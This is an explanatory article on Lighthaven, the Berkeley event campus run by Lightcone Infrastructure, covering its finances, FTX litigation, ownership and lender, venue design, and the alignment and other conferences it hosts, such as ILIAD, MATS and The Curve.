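# Lighthaven as a venue for AI alignment events, and the debate over insularity

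## What Lighthaven is, who runs it and who pays for it

Lighthaven is an event campus of about 30,000 square feet in downtown Berkeley, California. Its seven buildings used to be a hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, and organisations now rent them for conferences, retreats and residential programmes. Several of those organisations work on AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. They focus mainly on catastrophic risk.

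Lightcone Infrastructure, a small nonprofit led by Oliver Habryka, runs the campus. According to the EA Forum's *lightcone infrastructure* entry, Lightcone also built the current version of the online forum LessWrong, launched in 2017, and the AI Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers post and criticise each other's work. The people who gather around LessWrong and related blogs are known as the rationalist community, and they share an interest in reasoning well and in the risks from AI. Many also have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. EA is a main source of funds for AI safety.

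Lighthaven's owner, many of its tenants and most of its donors come from overlapping circles. Supporters think this helps researchers work together. Critics worry about insularity, a field's tendency to draw its people, ideas, money and criticism from within itself. Both sides rely on facts about who owns and funds the venue, most of which come from Lightcone.

### From hotel to campus

According to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone Infrastructure's late-2024 appeal for donations, Lightcone began as a team of web developers. It turned to physical space in mid-2021 because LessWrong users kept saying in interviews that they lacked collaborators and good feedback, problems that new website features could do little to fix. After a year or two of running a shared office in Berkeley, the Lightcone Offices, the team bought the hotel for $16.5M and spent about $6M renovating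 it. Lightcone had never owned real estate before, and a comment from the team in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* described the building as "extremely run-down". Because of water and mould damage, the work cost much more than Habryka had expected. Lightcone has also given a higher figure of $7M to $8M, which includes $1.2M for a neighbouring property.

The campus opened for general bookings in 2023. Lightcone Infrastructure's *the lighthaven campus is open for bookings* gave a rough price of $100 to $250 per person per day, settled case by case, with lower prices for projects that Lightcone thinks are good for the world. At those rates, a three-day conference for a hundred people would cost between $30,000 and $75,000. Lightcone also said it would rent to a wide variety of people to cover its costs. Outside organisations put on almost all the events. Lightcone itself organised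 two in 2025: LessOnline, a conference for bloggers, and Inkhaven, a month-long writing residency.

### The accounts

The figures for the campus come from Habryka's fundraising appeals for Lightcone Infrastructure, but they are detailed, and readers can check each year's forecast against the next year's appeal. The results for 2025 come from the appeal published at the end of that year.

| | 2024 forecast | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
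|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs | $0.8M | $1.6M | $1.6M | about $2.6M |
| Mortgage interest | $1.0M | $1.0M | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| Revenue | $1.0M | $1.8M | $2.6M | about $3.2M |
| Shortfall | $0.8M | $0.8M | none | about $0.4M |

The 2024 shortfall matched the forecast only because costs and revenue each exceeded their forecasts by $800,000. In 2025, revenue was about $600,000 above forecast, but running costs were about $1M above, and the campus missed its break-even target. Excluding interest, revenue exceeded running costs by about $200,000 in 2024 and $600,000 in 2025, but the venue does not yet earn enough to cover its debt payments.

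About $300,000 of the 2025 costs was property tax, from which Lightcone has applied for an exemption. Such applications take two to three years. If this one succeeds, Lightcone will get the money back, which would nearly close the year's $400,000 gap. That gap excludes the 2024 interest payment, which Lightcone had put off and had to make in 2025 on top of that year's payment. Including it, donors covered about $1.4M of campus costs in cash in 2025. They also covered $1.7M for Lightcone's other work, chiefly LessWrong, bringing the total to $3.1M.

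### How the funding narrowed

Lightcone planned Lighthaven when money for AI safety was plentiful, and Habryka never meant the campus to break even. The charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had supplied most of Lightcone's income. Two of the three no longer fund Lightcone, and the third gives less than it otherwise would.

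Habryka says that FTX granted Lightcone about $4M in 2022 and that Lightcone had spent nearly all of it, mostly on the Lightcone Offices and the two forums, before FTX collapsed that November. FTX had also put up a $1M escrow deposit for the hotel, money that a title company holds until a sale goes through. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, before anyone had returned the deposit. Habryka maintains that Lightcone never owned that money.

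The managers of the bankrupt estate wanted the money for FTX's creditors. Habryka says Lightcone offered them about $700,000, most of what it had left, and that they refused without making a counter-offer. He also concedes that Lightcone left some of the estate's messages unanswered in 2023, on legal advice he now thinks was a mistake. On 13 May 2024 the FTX companies sued in the Delaware bankruptcy court. The docket, PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists among the defendants Lightcone Infrastructure, Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an older rationalist nonprofit that was then Lightcone's legal parent.

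Lightcone settled later that year for $1.7M. It estimates that it gave up around half of what FTX had granted and spent a further 15% on legal fees. Lightcone did not have $1.7M, so the money came from SFF's parent organisation and from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian software billionaire known for Skype, who is SFF's main funder. They treated it as an advance on future gifts. Tallinn pays only half of any grant that SFF's process recommends for Lightcone, until the withheld halves total $1.29M.

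The complaint alleged that FTX grants had helped to buy and renovate the hotel, but Lightcone denies that FTX ever gave it money directly for the campus. The denial looks right about the purchase, because a loan from another lender covered the price, although FTX's deposit helped to secure the deal. FTX's indirect influence is clearer, because Lightcone openly acknowledges it. FTX had urged the team to expand aggressively, and Lightcone guesses that nobody would have backed such a risky project if FTX had not been around.

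Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, stopped funding Lightcone for a different reason. It mostly makes grant recommendations to Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which no longer accepts recommendations to fund Lightcone. Habryka attributes this to Moskovitz's concern for reputation, and says the foundation will not fund "rationality community building" even where that is only a fraction of an organisation's work. According to Habryka, most of Coefficient Giving's AI safety staff still think LessWrong is well worth funding and Lightcone's other projects are at least promising.

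Eli Rose, one of those staff, worked on several of the earlier grants and has publicly confirmed part of this. In a comment that Lightcone Infrastructure reprints, he wrote that LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety. But he also wrote that Open Philanthropy had not decided on further funding before Good Ventures left the area, and that he did not know what it would have decided. He had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects, which include Lighthaven, so his endorsement is good evidence for the value of the forums but very little evidence about the campus.

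That left SFF, which asks a rotating group of recommenders to judge applications. Lightcone is at a disadvantage there because about half of the recommenders have had to recuse themselves from judging its applications, as they are friends with its staff. The repayment deal with Tallinn then halves whatever the others recommend. In 2024, Habryka estimated very roughly that Lightcone could count on a sixth of its 2022 funding. By then, its budget had fallen from $8M a year to $3M.

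Individual donors have covered much of the shortfall. In 2023, when Lightcone Infrastructure was seeking $3M to $6M, the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1M each and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000. A donor known as Drethelin gave $150,000 to open the next year's appeal, and part of the grounds is now named after the donor.

By the end of 2025, Lightcone had less than a month of spending in the bank. Habryka wrote in that year's appeal that about $2M would keep everything going through 2026. If Lightcone raised less than $1.4M, he wrote, "I expect we will shut down" and begin selling Lighthaven. SFF offered to add 12.5% to donations, up to $325,000. Lightcone had applied for 25%, but the repayment deal cut it in half. Rental income was also likely to fall, because MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers that had brought in about $1.2M of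 the year's revenue, was moving to its own space.

The appeal seems to have passed the lower threshold but not the higher one. In June 2026 the campaign's page on the donation site Every.org, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), showed $1,457,155 against a goal of $2M. The total may be higher, since Lightcone had invited large cryptocurrency donors to give outside the site and kept a separate count on LessWrong that included SFF's match. Lighthaven was still open that month. Its revenue for 2026 was projected at about $3.5M, and it had few bookings yet for the autumn.

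### What "community-owned" means

Lighthaven is community-owned only in the sense that a nonprofit run by members of the rationalist community owns the company that holds the property. It is not a cooperative, and the researchers, writers and conference organisers who use the campus hold no shares in it.

According to the FTX complaint, Lightcone Rose Garden LLC bought the hotel in November 2022. Lightcone Infrastructure was then a project inside CFAR, which reported the real estate and the debt in its own tax returns for 2022 to 2024. Habryka had set up a separate corporation under the Lightcone name, but wrote in 2024 that it had done nothing except receive $50 in its bank account. Lightcone has since become a separate registered charity. Its 2025 accounts list the campus under "Lighthaven LLC", a subsidiary of the nonprofit, and Habryka does not explain there whether this is Lightcone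 Rose Garden LLC under a new name.

The lender is Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company owned by Tallinn. A LessWrong user noticed the name in the Alameda County Recorder's records soon after the sale and asked about it in *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*, which drew no replies. The FTX complaint later gave the terms. Slimrock lent $20M, with $16.5M for the purchase and $3.5M for renovation. It received a deed of trust, which lets a lender take the property if the borrower defaults, and an assignment of rents, which gives it a claim on the property's income. Lightcone's annual payment of $1M is 5% interest on the loan and repays none of the principal.

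A sale may leave an owner little after repaying a loan that size. Lightcone values the campus at about $20M as an event venue, and at perhaps $15M to a buyer who would turn it back into an ordinary hotel. At either price most of the proceeds would go to Tallinn, and the lower price would not fully repay him. When people asked whether the FTX suit put Lighthaven at risk, Habryka replied that a company of Tallinn's owned all of the equity. He was wrong about who held the title, but his answer fairly summarized who stood to get the proceeds.

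Tallinn is the mortgage lender, the main funder of the one large institution that still supports Lightcone, and one of the two parties that advanced the FTX settlement. Part of what other donors give goes to his company as interest. He has been a patient creditor, agreeing to delay a $1M payment by several months. The venue's survival depends heavily on his goodwill, though none of this shows that he has any say over which events the campus hosts.

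Lightcone makes the daily decisions. Most of the people who use the campus are customers. *Lighthaven is quite different from the Lightcone Offices* explains that Lightcone now charges for most things and that only 10 to 20 people, including its own team, are permanent residents. Donors who give more than $2,000 get a plaque, and those who give more than $20,000 can have a meeting room or gazebo named after them. When a commenter asked in 2024 whether donors could support LessWrong and Lighthaven separately, Habryka said he saw no way to let them choose, though he would take their preferences into account.

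In *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, the critic Mikhail Samin wrote that friends of his regretted donating once they heard that Lighthaven would rent to groups whose work they thought dangerous. They had taken the campus for a place with a mission, as its website suggests, and felt they had paid for something closer to an ordinary conference business. Habryka replied in the comments that many of the post's claims about him and Lightcone were false. But he had been open about the general rental policy. In 2024 he wrote that the campus would rent to nearly anyone who paid enough to make it worthwhile, and that it might well host retreats for teams at the leading AI companies, whose work he condemns more than almost anyone's.

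## The argument that a dedicated venue helps researchers work together

Lightcone could have helped researchers meet by giving them money for hotel bookings. Its case for running its own campus has four premises:

1. Research suffers more from a shortage of collaborators and detailed feedback than from a shortage of online tools.
2. The layout of a venue changes how people talk to each other there.
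3. An owner can alter a site and put it to uses that a hotel would forbid.
4. Some visitors will return for longer stays, until a lasting group of researchers has formed around the campus.

The case for Lighthaven depends on the claims about layout and ownership as well as the one about collaborators. If only the claim about collaborators is true, a rented ballroom would work just as well. Lightcone's larger ambitions for the campus depend on people staying.

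### Does meeting in person help?

The claim about collaborators began with Lightcone's interviews of LessWrong users. In The Bayesian Conspiracy's *The Deep Lore of Lighthaven with Oliver Habryka*, a podcast episode from late 2024, Habryka said the team had interviewed many of the site's core contributors roughly once a year. Around 2020, the contributors were asking for better co-founders and a place to engage deeply with ideas. In 2021 Lightcone held a retreat for about 80 people and asked them at the end whether it should build a campus. Habryka recalls that 75 to 80% said they would seriously consider changing their lives, including where they lived, to be part of a campus. He knew the answers were likely to be biased, since they had just spent a year and a half of the pandemic mostly on their own.

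The interviews support a narrower claim than the one Lightcone makes. The contributors were comparing in-person contact with further features for a website they already used, so their answers are weak evidence about the value of online tools in general. Lightcone's own history suggests that such tools can be very valuable. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, a newcomer in 2017 needed more than 200 hours to understand alignment research from public writing, if it was possible at all, but by 2020 many people could do so by spending 20 to 30 hours reading the best posts on LessWrong.

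Lightcone can also point to writing that grew out of a meeting. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a widely read 2022 story about an AI catastrophe, at a Lightcone retreat held before the organization bought the hotel. The story was partly a reply to other guests who had said they found it hard to picture AI becoming powerful very suddenly.

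A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) studied medical researchers who were responding to an opportunity to apply for a grant. Bringing randomly chosen researchers together in the same room raised the chance that a given pair would apply together from 0.16% to 0.28%, an increase of 75%. The researchers came from Harvard Medical School, and the session lasted 90 minutes, according to a World Bank blog post on the experiment. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the effect was about a third as large as that of working in the same hospital or clinical area.

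In absolute terms, this is one extra joint application for about every 830 pairs. But a hundred people at a conference form 4,950 pairs, and if every pair got the same boost, about six more would apply together. The real number would probably be lower, because nobody at a conference spends 90 minutes with everyone else, and the medical researchers already had a grant to apply for. Some of the new pairs may also have replaced pairs that would have formed elsewhere, since a researcher who finds a partner in the room can stop looking.

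An earlier version of the paper, *Collocation and Scientific Collaboration*, found larger effects for previous co-authors, for pairs that included a woman and for pairs working on similar clinical areas. A short meeting may therefore do more for people who already know each other's work than for strangers. *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration*, a study of chemists, found that lower travel costs led to more novel and higher-quality projects, and to more projects that combined knowledge from different subfields. Good scientists in weak local environments gained the most. If the same is true of alignment research, Lighthaven may help visitors who live far from Berkeley the most.

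Neither study concerns Lighthaven. Both show what happens when people meet who would otherwise meet less often or not at all. An organiser choosing between Lighthaven and a hotel will bring the same people together either way. Sharing a building is also not enough to produce new collaborations, as few arose in the Lightcone Offices. Any advantage Lighthaven has over a hotel has to come from the site itself and how Lightcone runs it.

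### Nooks and hallways

At an ordinary conference centre, people who want to talk usually end up standing in a hallway. Nothing limits the size of these groups, and Habryka says they often grow past twenty. Lighthaven instead has many indoor and outdoor nooks. Lightcone Infrastructure designed the site for relaxed conversations among two to six people, and most nooks become uncomfortable at about eight, so a growing group tends to split. Habryka took much of this design from Christopher Alexander, an architect whose book *A Pattern Language* catalogues features that make buildings and towns pleasant to use.

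People at a conference also need to find each other, which closed booths would make harder. Habryka calls his solution "privacy with mutual visibility". He took the idea from the venue of the 2021 retreat, a ranch with five buildings around a large field. Guests sat on the porches or on couches in the middle, far enough apart to talk privately but in plain sight. Anyone who wanted to join a group walked towards it, and had 15 or 20 seconds to see whether its members turned to greet them or carried on talking. Habryka told The Bayesian Conspiracy that about 60% of the time he decided the group wanted to be left alone.

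The retreat's success is only partly evidence for the venue's layout, because the organisers also set rules that an organiser could use in a hotel. They acted out several ways to answer someone who asks to join a conversation, such as letting them in on condition that they listen quietly for 20 minutes. They tried to keep sessions to nine or ten people. Anyone who wanted to lead a session had to write a memo of at least two pages, which everybody read in silence at the start.

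Visitors to Lighthaven describe the kind of conversation Habryka was aiming for. *Lighthaven DC*, a 2026 feasibility study for a similar venue in Washington, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote after LessOnline in 2025 that it felt like "a single conversational archipelago". The blogger nomagicpill, who went to the same event, never felt intimidated about approaching people, and sometimes talked with someone for half an hour before learning that they held a prestigious job. The blogger made no lasting friendships there, but guessed that a handful of other guests had.

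Nobody seems to have compared conversations at Lighthaven with those at a similar hotel, and the campus has other advantages that could explain what visitors enjoy. *Lighthaven DC* notes that Berkeley's climate makes the gardens usable for much of the year. The study's author began writing it in a Lighthaven gazebo on a February day too warm for a sweater. The study also notes that the local community has spent more than a decade developing its social norms, which a new building elsewhere would lack. One drawback of the layout is that the main gathering space holds about 300 people, and the largest sessions at LessOnline, which drew over 600 people in 2025, strain it.

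### What an owner can change

Lightcone spent about a year rebuilding the hotel around these ideas, and it allows changes to the space that few hotels would. It covered the walls of many rooms with whiteboards, and it can turn offices into bedrooms within days when a residential programme needs them. When it opened the campus for bookings, it told organisers that the space was modular and that it could put up walls for them.

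Still, a tenant with an unusually flexible landlord could do much of this. Before buying the hotel, Lightcone asked to rent all of it for two months and negotiated permission to start renovating some of the worst rooms. *Lighthaven DC* treats permanence as the real requirement, and a long lease with stable financing would meet it. Even as an owner, Lightcone needs city permits for most improvements and some repairs, though it bought the hotel's licence with the building and did not have to change the zoning. Ownership mainly protects the investment, because a tenant who spends millions on renovations can lose them when the lease ends. An owner can also lose them by failing to pay the mortgage, which has nearly happened to Lightcone.

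Lightcone's choice of which events to host may matter more than its control over the physical space. According to *Lighthaven DC*, Lightcone charges some organisers nothing, and often hosts experimental events when it could rent the dates to someone who would pay more. It also helps inexperienced organisers. Austin Chen had the idea for Manifest, a festival about prediction markets, while walking around the campus during a meetup. In a comment that Lightcone Infrastructure reprints, Chen says that Habryka took to the idea and guided a "greenhorn team" through the layout, catering, security and equipment. If Manifest would not exist without Lighthaven, the campus deserves credit for the whole event and not just for a nicer setting. Chen is a satisfied customer whose comment appears in a fundraising appeal, but the account is specific, and Manifest has since become an annual event.

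### The river and the shore

Lightcone wants Lighthaven to become more than a good conference centre. Habryka imagines visitors staying for a weekend, fellows on programmes for several weeks, visiting fellows for some months, and researchers or whole organisations for years. Each group would supply members for the next. He compares the flow of new people to a river, and the people who settle to the sediment that builds up its shore. Lightcone's late-2024 appeal says "We pick the best" of the people who attend events and fellowships.

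MATS was the clearest example of a programme that brought new people through Lighthaven. It ran there twice a year, its fellows got to know the people already working there, and some of the most promising became interested in staying. The long-term community was still small in late 2024. Lightcone Infrastructure named six people whom it supported on the campus long-term, and Habryka put the wider circle of researchers, writers and entrepreneurs at 15 to 20. Asked on The Bayesian Conspiracy whether Lighthaven had met his expectations, he said it was hard to tell so early. He would be disappointed if it never got any further, but would accept it remaining a great conference centre if he found something more important to work on. MATS has since moved to its own space, which makes the long-term community harder to build because Lighthaven has lost a regular supply of new fellows.

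Even results from a much larger group of residents would be hard to interpret, because Lightcone picks people it already thinks are good, and their work might have been just as good elsewhere. A fair test would compare them with similar researchers who were never invited or who declined.

Habryka suggested a different test: whether writing and research on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum improve. He thinks readers who become active contributors usually take three or four years to do so, with a lot of in-person contact along the way. In late 2024, he expected to wait another two or three years for an answer. A year later, Lightcone Infrastructure reported little new evidence on whether LessWrong was producing intellectual progress.

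### What organisers would pay

The prices that organisers accept give a quicker measure of Lighthaven's value. In 2024 Lightcone negotiated with many organisations it already knew by asking for their willingness to pay, meaning the highest price at which they would still choose Lighthaven over the next best venue. It then estimated its marginal cost, which is the extra expense of hosting that particular event, and charged the midpoint:

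price = (marginal cost + willingness to pay) ÷ 2

Suppose an event costs Lightcone $100 and the organiser would pay up to $200. At a price of $150, each side comes out $50 ahead. The event's gross value to the organiser is $200, or 1.33 times Lightcone's revenue. Subtracting the marginal cost leaves a net surplus of $100, or 0.67 times revenue.

These proportions are realistic, because organisers on average put the value at about twice the marginal cost. Lightcone Infrastructure expected $2.8M in revenue over the following twelve months and multiplied it by 1.33 to get $3.72M. It concluded that Lighthaven was worth funding if it cost less than that, at least for donors who thought the organisations using it were worth funding. A year later, Lightcone repeated the calculation with revenue of $3.1M and got $4.12M.

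Lightcone presents the $3.72M as an estimate of surplus, but it is a gross figure that includes the expense of hosting the events. The net surplus, about $1.87M, is available to cover fixed costs such as the mortgage and property tax. The gross value should therefore be compared with total costs, and the net surplus with fixed costs only. Lighthaven's total costs in 2025 were about $3.6M, which is less than the gross value. On Lightcone's assumptions, then, the campus was worth having that year even though it lost money.

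Some of those assumptions are doubtful. The ratio of two to one comes from organisations that Lightcone already had relationships with, and Lightcone applied it to every other booking. The formula also gives organisers a reason to understate what they would pay, because every dollar they take off their maximum takes 50 cents off the price. An organiser who would pay $200 but says $160 gets the event for $130 instead of $150. Such understatement would make Lightcone's estimate too low. Habryka also thinks the estimate is too low, because many organisers raised their valuations after the event. But some clients are friends or supporters of Lightcone, and they may have named generous figures to help it survive.

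The calculation leaves out effects on people outside the deal. If two researchers meet at a workshop and write something useful, their readers benefit, but the organiser has little reason to pay more for that. A workshop can also harm other people by spreading a bad idea. Habryka says the benefits to outsiders are "really hard to estimate". He guesses that 1% of the thousand most important conversations in the Bay Area that year, or ten conversations, took place during events at Lighthaven.

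Organisers' willingness to pay is also weak evidence for the design, because it depends on what else they could book. If the nearest suitable hotel charges $180 and an organiser thinks Lighthaven is worth $20 more, the organiser will pay up to $200, but only $20 of that reflects the nooks, the whiteboards and Lighthaven's other advantages. Berkeley is short of hotel rooms, according to *Lighthaven DC*, and Lighthaven charges less than hotels do for similar spaces. Some of the value that organisers report may come from having an affordable place to put a few hundred people.

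### Ratings and writing

Visitors have rated the campus highly. By late 2024, conferences that had asked about the venue gave it an average rating of 9.4 out of 10, with a median of 10, and Lightcone Infrastructure wrote that every annual conference wanted to come back. The 360 people who filled in the feedback form for LessOnline in 2025 gave the venue 9.1 and the event itself 8.5. LessOnline returned for a third year in June 2026, with tickets starting at $550, according to *LessOnline ticket sales are live*.

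These scores can't be compared with scores for a hotel, because Lightcone did not ask the same people to rate one. They also measure enjoyment rather than collaboration. For example, nomagicpill left without a lasting friendship but was almost certain to go again.

The figures from Inkhaven come closer to measuring what people produce at Lighthaven. In November 2025, 41 writers paid to spend the month there and publish a blog post every day. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, they wrote about 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month, or 28%. Their posts received an average of 50 karma, a score based on readers' votes, against 27.8 for other posts. They also wrote 11 of the month's 20 highest-scoring posts, about twice their share of all posts.

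The writers were clearly productive, but it is less clear how much the campus contributed. A rule that people must publish daily would increase output in any building, and Lightcone has no figures for a similar residency held elsewhere. Average karma is also a limited measure of the writing's quality. A post a day from 41 people would come to about 1,230 in a month, so most of their work probably appeared somewhere other than LessWrong. If they saved their best pieces for the site, the average overstates the quality of the rest. The people who vote on LessWrong also belong to the same community as those who ran the residency, so karma measures how popular Inkhaven's writing was within that community, not whether anyone outside found it valuable.

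## ILIAD and other alignment events at the campus

ILIAD, a conference series on the mathematical theory of alignment, has brought researchers to Lighthaven every year since it began in 2024.

### The first conference

*Announcing ILIAD* (Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2024) invited applications for a conference from 28 August to 3 September. About 120 people attended, according to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, 2025). Tickets were free, and ILIAD offered help with travel and accommodation to people who needed it. Some participants could sleep in shared rooms on the campus. Far more people applied than there were places, so the organisers turned many away.

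Much of the programme was an unconference, in which participants propose and lead their own sessions. For people who found that much freedom daunting, the organisers also planned ordinary sessions and a set of workshop tracks. Four tracks covered particular research areas:

- The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which uses geometry and statistics to study how a neural network's errors change as its internal settings change.
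- Researchers in agent foundations use logic, game theory and decision theory to ask how agents form beliefs, pursue goals and cooperate.
- Researchers on causal incentives build models of cause and effect to work out what an AI system has reason to do.
- Computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield pioneered, is a way of analysing how a complex system stores and processes information.

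The alignment researcher John Wentworth led a fifth track on how these areas fit together and where the field was going.

Crutchfield and Daniel Murfet of the University of Melbourne were among the eleven speakers confirmed in advance. Most of the others already worked on alignment. ILIAD therefore drew on a good deal of physics and mathematics but brought in relatively few researchers in those subjects from outside alignment. Grouping people by research area may have helped them find collaborators, as early results from the Harvard experiment suggest.

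In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) argued that most alignment researchers avoid the hardest problems and work on easier ones. He thought ILIAD, which he had helped to run as a track leader, had attracted the right people, and wrote that most of them saw ways to tackle the hard problems. He wanted the field to recruit more people with the skills of a physics postdoc, and thought they should form a community mostly separate from existing alignment research, with more venues of their own. One reviewer of the post wrote that ILIAD participants were split over his view of the field.

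### The proceedings

Wentworth wanted theorists to keep more to themselves, but the organisers were trying to connect them with academia. No academic journal was well suited to abstract, long-term alignment research, and much of it appeared on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which many academics did not take seriously. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel believed that an early conference followed by a journal had sped up fields such as game theory and cybernetics. They decided to try the same approach, starting with a volume of peer-reviewed papers from ILIAD.

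The first issue came out in April 2025 with nine workshop papers. Enough people had submitted work, which had been the organisers' main worry, and they thought the overall quality was good. They were blunt about the rest:

- The issue took more than eight months, when they thought two should be the limit.
- They had little experience of peer review.
- They assigned each author two papers to review at random, so people often judged work outside their expertise.
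- They struggled to apply a consistent standard, and the job was a heavy burden on top of their main work.

The nine papers are a concrete result, but they are weak evidence that the campus helped. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel do not mention whether any began in a conversation at Lighthaven, and the contributors may have done most of the research before they arrived. The venue didn't cause the delays either, since most of the reviewing presumably happened after everyone had gone home.

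For the second issue, the organisers planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and about $400 for an exceptional one, whether or not the reviewer liked the paper. They would post submissions publicly during the review and let anyone comment. A reviewer would write a second abstract for each accepted paper to help readers decide whether to read it. The organisers thanked Habryka for discussing the plans with them, so Lightcone contributed slightly more to the project than the venue.

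The proceedings have since led to a plan for a permanent journal. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) described it in *An Alignment Journal* as a venue for theoretical work that deserves closer scrutiny than a blog post gets but suits few machine-learning conferences. The journal's advisers include Scott Aaronson and Marcus Hutter, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind known for a mathematical model of general intelligence. In the comments, the editors called the ILIAD conferences a precursor to the journal.

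One reader complained that the announcement seemed to be written for LessWrong users, citing phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact". The editors replied that this was how they tended to talk, and promised to use more conventional language. In a follow-up, also called *An Alignment Journal*, they said they would recruit reviewers from the whole research community instead of relying on a conference's usual pool. If the journal lasts, it may become ILIAD's most important result, though its editors will deserve more of the credit than the campus.

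### ODYSSEY and ILIAD 2026

The second conference, ODYSSEY, ran at Lighthaven from 25 to 29 August 2025. The organisers again offered free tickets and expected more than 100 people (ILIAD 2025). The announced topics now included scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check) and safety by debate (having AI systems argue against each other before a judge). The organisers planned to offer featured talks to authors whose papers had been provisionally accepted. At least some of the reviewing therefore had to happen before the conference, which gave reviewers a deadline they had not had the first time.

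Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance* wrongly describes the series as a defence-policy event, but it includes a copy of ODYSSEY's website. One confirmed attendee was Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University and the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. Together, the website and the original announcement also name eight of the eleven speakers from 2024. Lightcone hopes to build a group that keeps coming back, but this also leaves fewer prominent places for newcomers.

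ILIAD's *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* schedules the third conference for 3 to 7 August 2026, again at Lighthaven, with a target of 150 to 200 attendees.

By then Iliad was also an organisation that ran its own training programmes. *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* (2026) advertised a three-week introduction to alignment at Lighthaven from 10 to 28 August, straight after the conference. Iliad would select applicants by their "estimated mathematical strength" and give them up to $5,000 for travel and housing. Habryka wants short events to lead to longer stays like this one.

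Iliad chose London for its longest programme, a three-month research fellowship starting in September. Two of its three autumn courses were also due to be held there, at a shared office called LISA. Anyone going on to the fellowship from the August course in Berkeley would have to move to London.

### How far Lighthaven is an alignment venue

MATS was a much larger presence on the campus than ILIAD. It booked five months of 2025 and supplied more than a third of Lighthaven's revenue that year.

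In a post from the end of 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure said it expected less revenue growth in 2026 partly because MATS was moving to its own space for its "2025 summer program". The year must be a slip for 2026, since MATS had already finished its summer 2025 programme, which ran from 16 June to 22 August. MATS ran two ten-week programmes a year, or about four and a half months in total, and both of the 2025 programmes probably took place at Lighthaven.

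According to *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing on an effective altruism website, most fellows would spend June to August 2026 in Berkeley. MATS was therefore leaving the campus but staying in the city. Its fellows could still come to Lighthaven for events, but they would no longer live and work alongside the long-term residents there.

Lightcone expects to earn more without MATS in the long run, because MATS paid less per day than almost every other client. Lightcone therefore has a financial reason to prefer short conferences, even though it hopes to host long stays. ILIAD's conference and course were due to fill 24 days of August 2026, compared with the five months MATS had booked the year before.

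Many of the other events at the campus are about different subjects. While Iliad's course was still running, the campus was due to host EAGxBerkeley, a regional effective altruism conference on a wide range of causes, planned for about 500 people from 21 to 23 August. The organisers gave priority to applicants with ties to the region. They also warned that the campus, a former hotel, has limited wheelchair access and does not comply with the Americans with Disabilities Act. Some people may therefore be unable to use parts of the site, even if an event's organisers welcome them.

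The Progress Conference comes from a different movement, one that studies and promotes scientific, technological and economic progress. Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2026* announced a third year at Lighthaven, from 8 to 11 October, with about 400 invited guests. The previous year's event drew more than 350 people, according to the institute's *Progress Conference 2025*. One guest described sessions on subjects far from alignment, such as longevity biotechnology.

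The Curve is about AI, but its organisers deliberately invite people who disagree. The first event, in 2024, had 220 participants. *The Curve 2025* (2025), by the Golden Gate Institute for AI, gives a planned attendance of 250 for the event at Lighthaven from 3 to 5 October 2025. Eli Pariser, in *What I Saw Around The Curve*, put attendance at about 350, including AI company leaders, safety activists, lobbyists and journalists.

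Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve* gives the location of the 2026 conference only as Berkeley, but it describes a venue built around conversation nooks, so the venue was probably Lighthaven again. The speakers scheduled for 2 to 4 October included the president of the SEIU (a large service workers' union), two members of Congress, and the head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

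Some of these guests have little in common with the rationalist community. Joe Allen covers transhumanism for *War Room*, Steve Bannon's populist political show, and arrived at Lighthaven wary of the ideas he would meet there. In *Reflections on The Curve*, he wrote that he enjoyed himself and that "Something about the vibe made learning irresistible." The conference's organisers published his account, but it still shows that a campus run by rationalists can host people who distrust much of what rationalists believe.

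The range of opinion at The Curve still has a limit. Attendance in 2026 was by invitation only, and the organisers wrote that all participants expect AI to be a transformative technology. Participants may disagree about whether that is good or what to do about it, but someone who thinks AI is mostly hype would be unlikely to be invited.

Lighthaven was a major alignment venue in 2025, largely because of MATS. In 2026 it looked more like a general conference centre with a few regular alignment events.

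### Conferences that travel

Alignment researchers can also meet without a permanent campus. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, holds its Alignment Workshops in different cities. Tan (2024) reported in *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* that 129 people attended the Vienna workshop on 21 July 2024, just before the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the largest meetings in machine learning. About 250 researchers came to a social event afterwards, and nearly 100 joined an unconference the next day.

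Nicholas Carlini, an expert on inputs designed to make machine-learning systems fail, spoke in Vienna. He said his field had produced thousands of papers in a decade but made little progress, and he urged alignment researchers to choose their problems more carefully.

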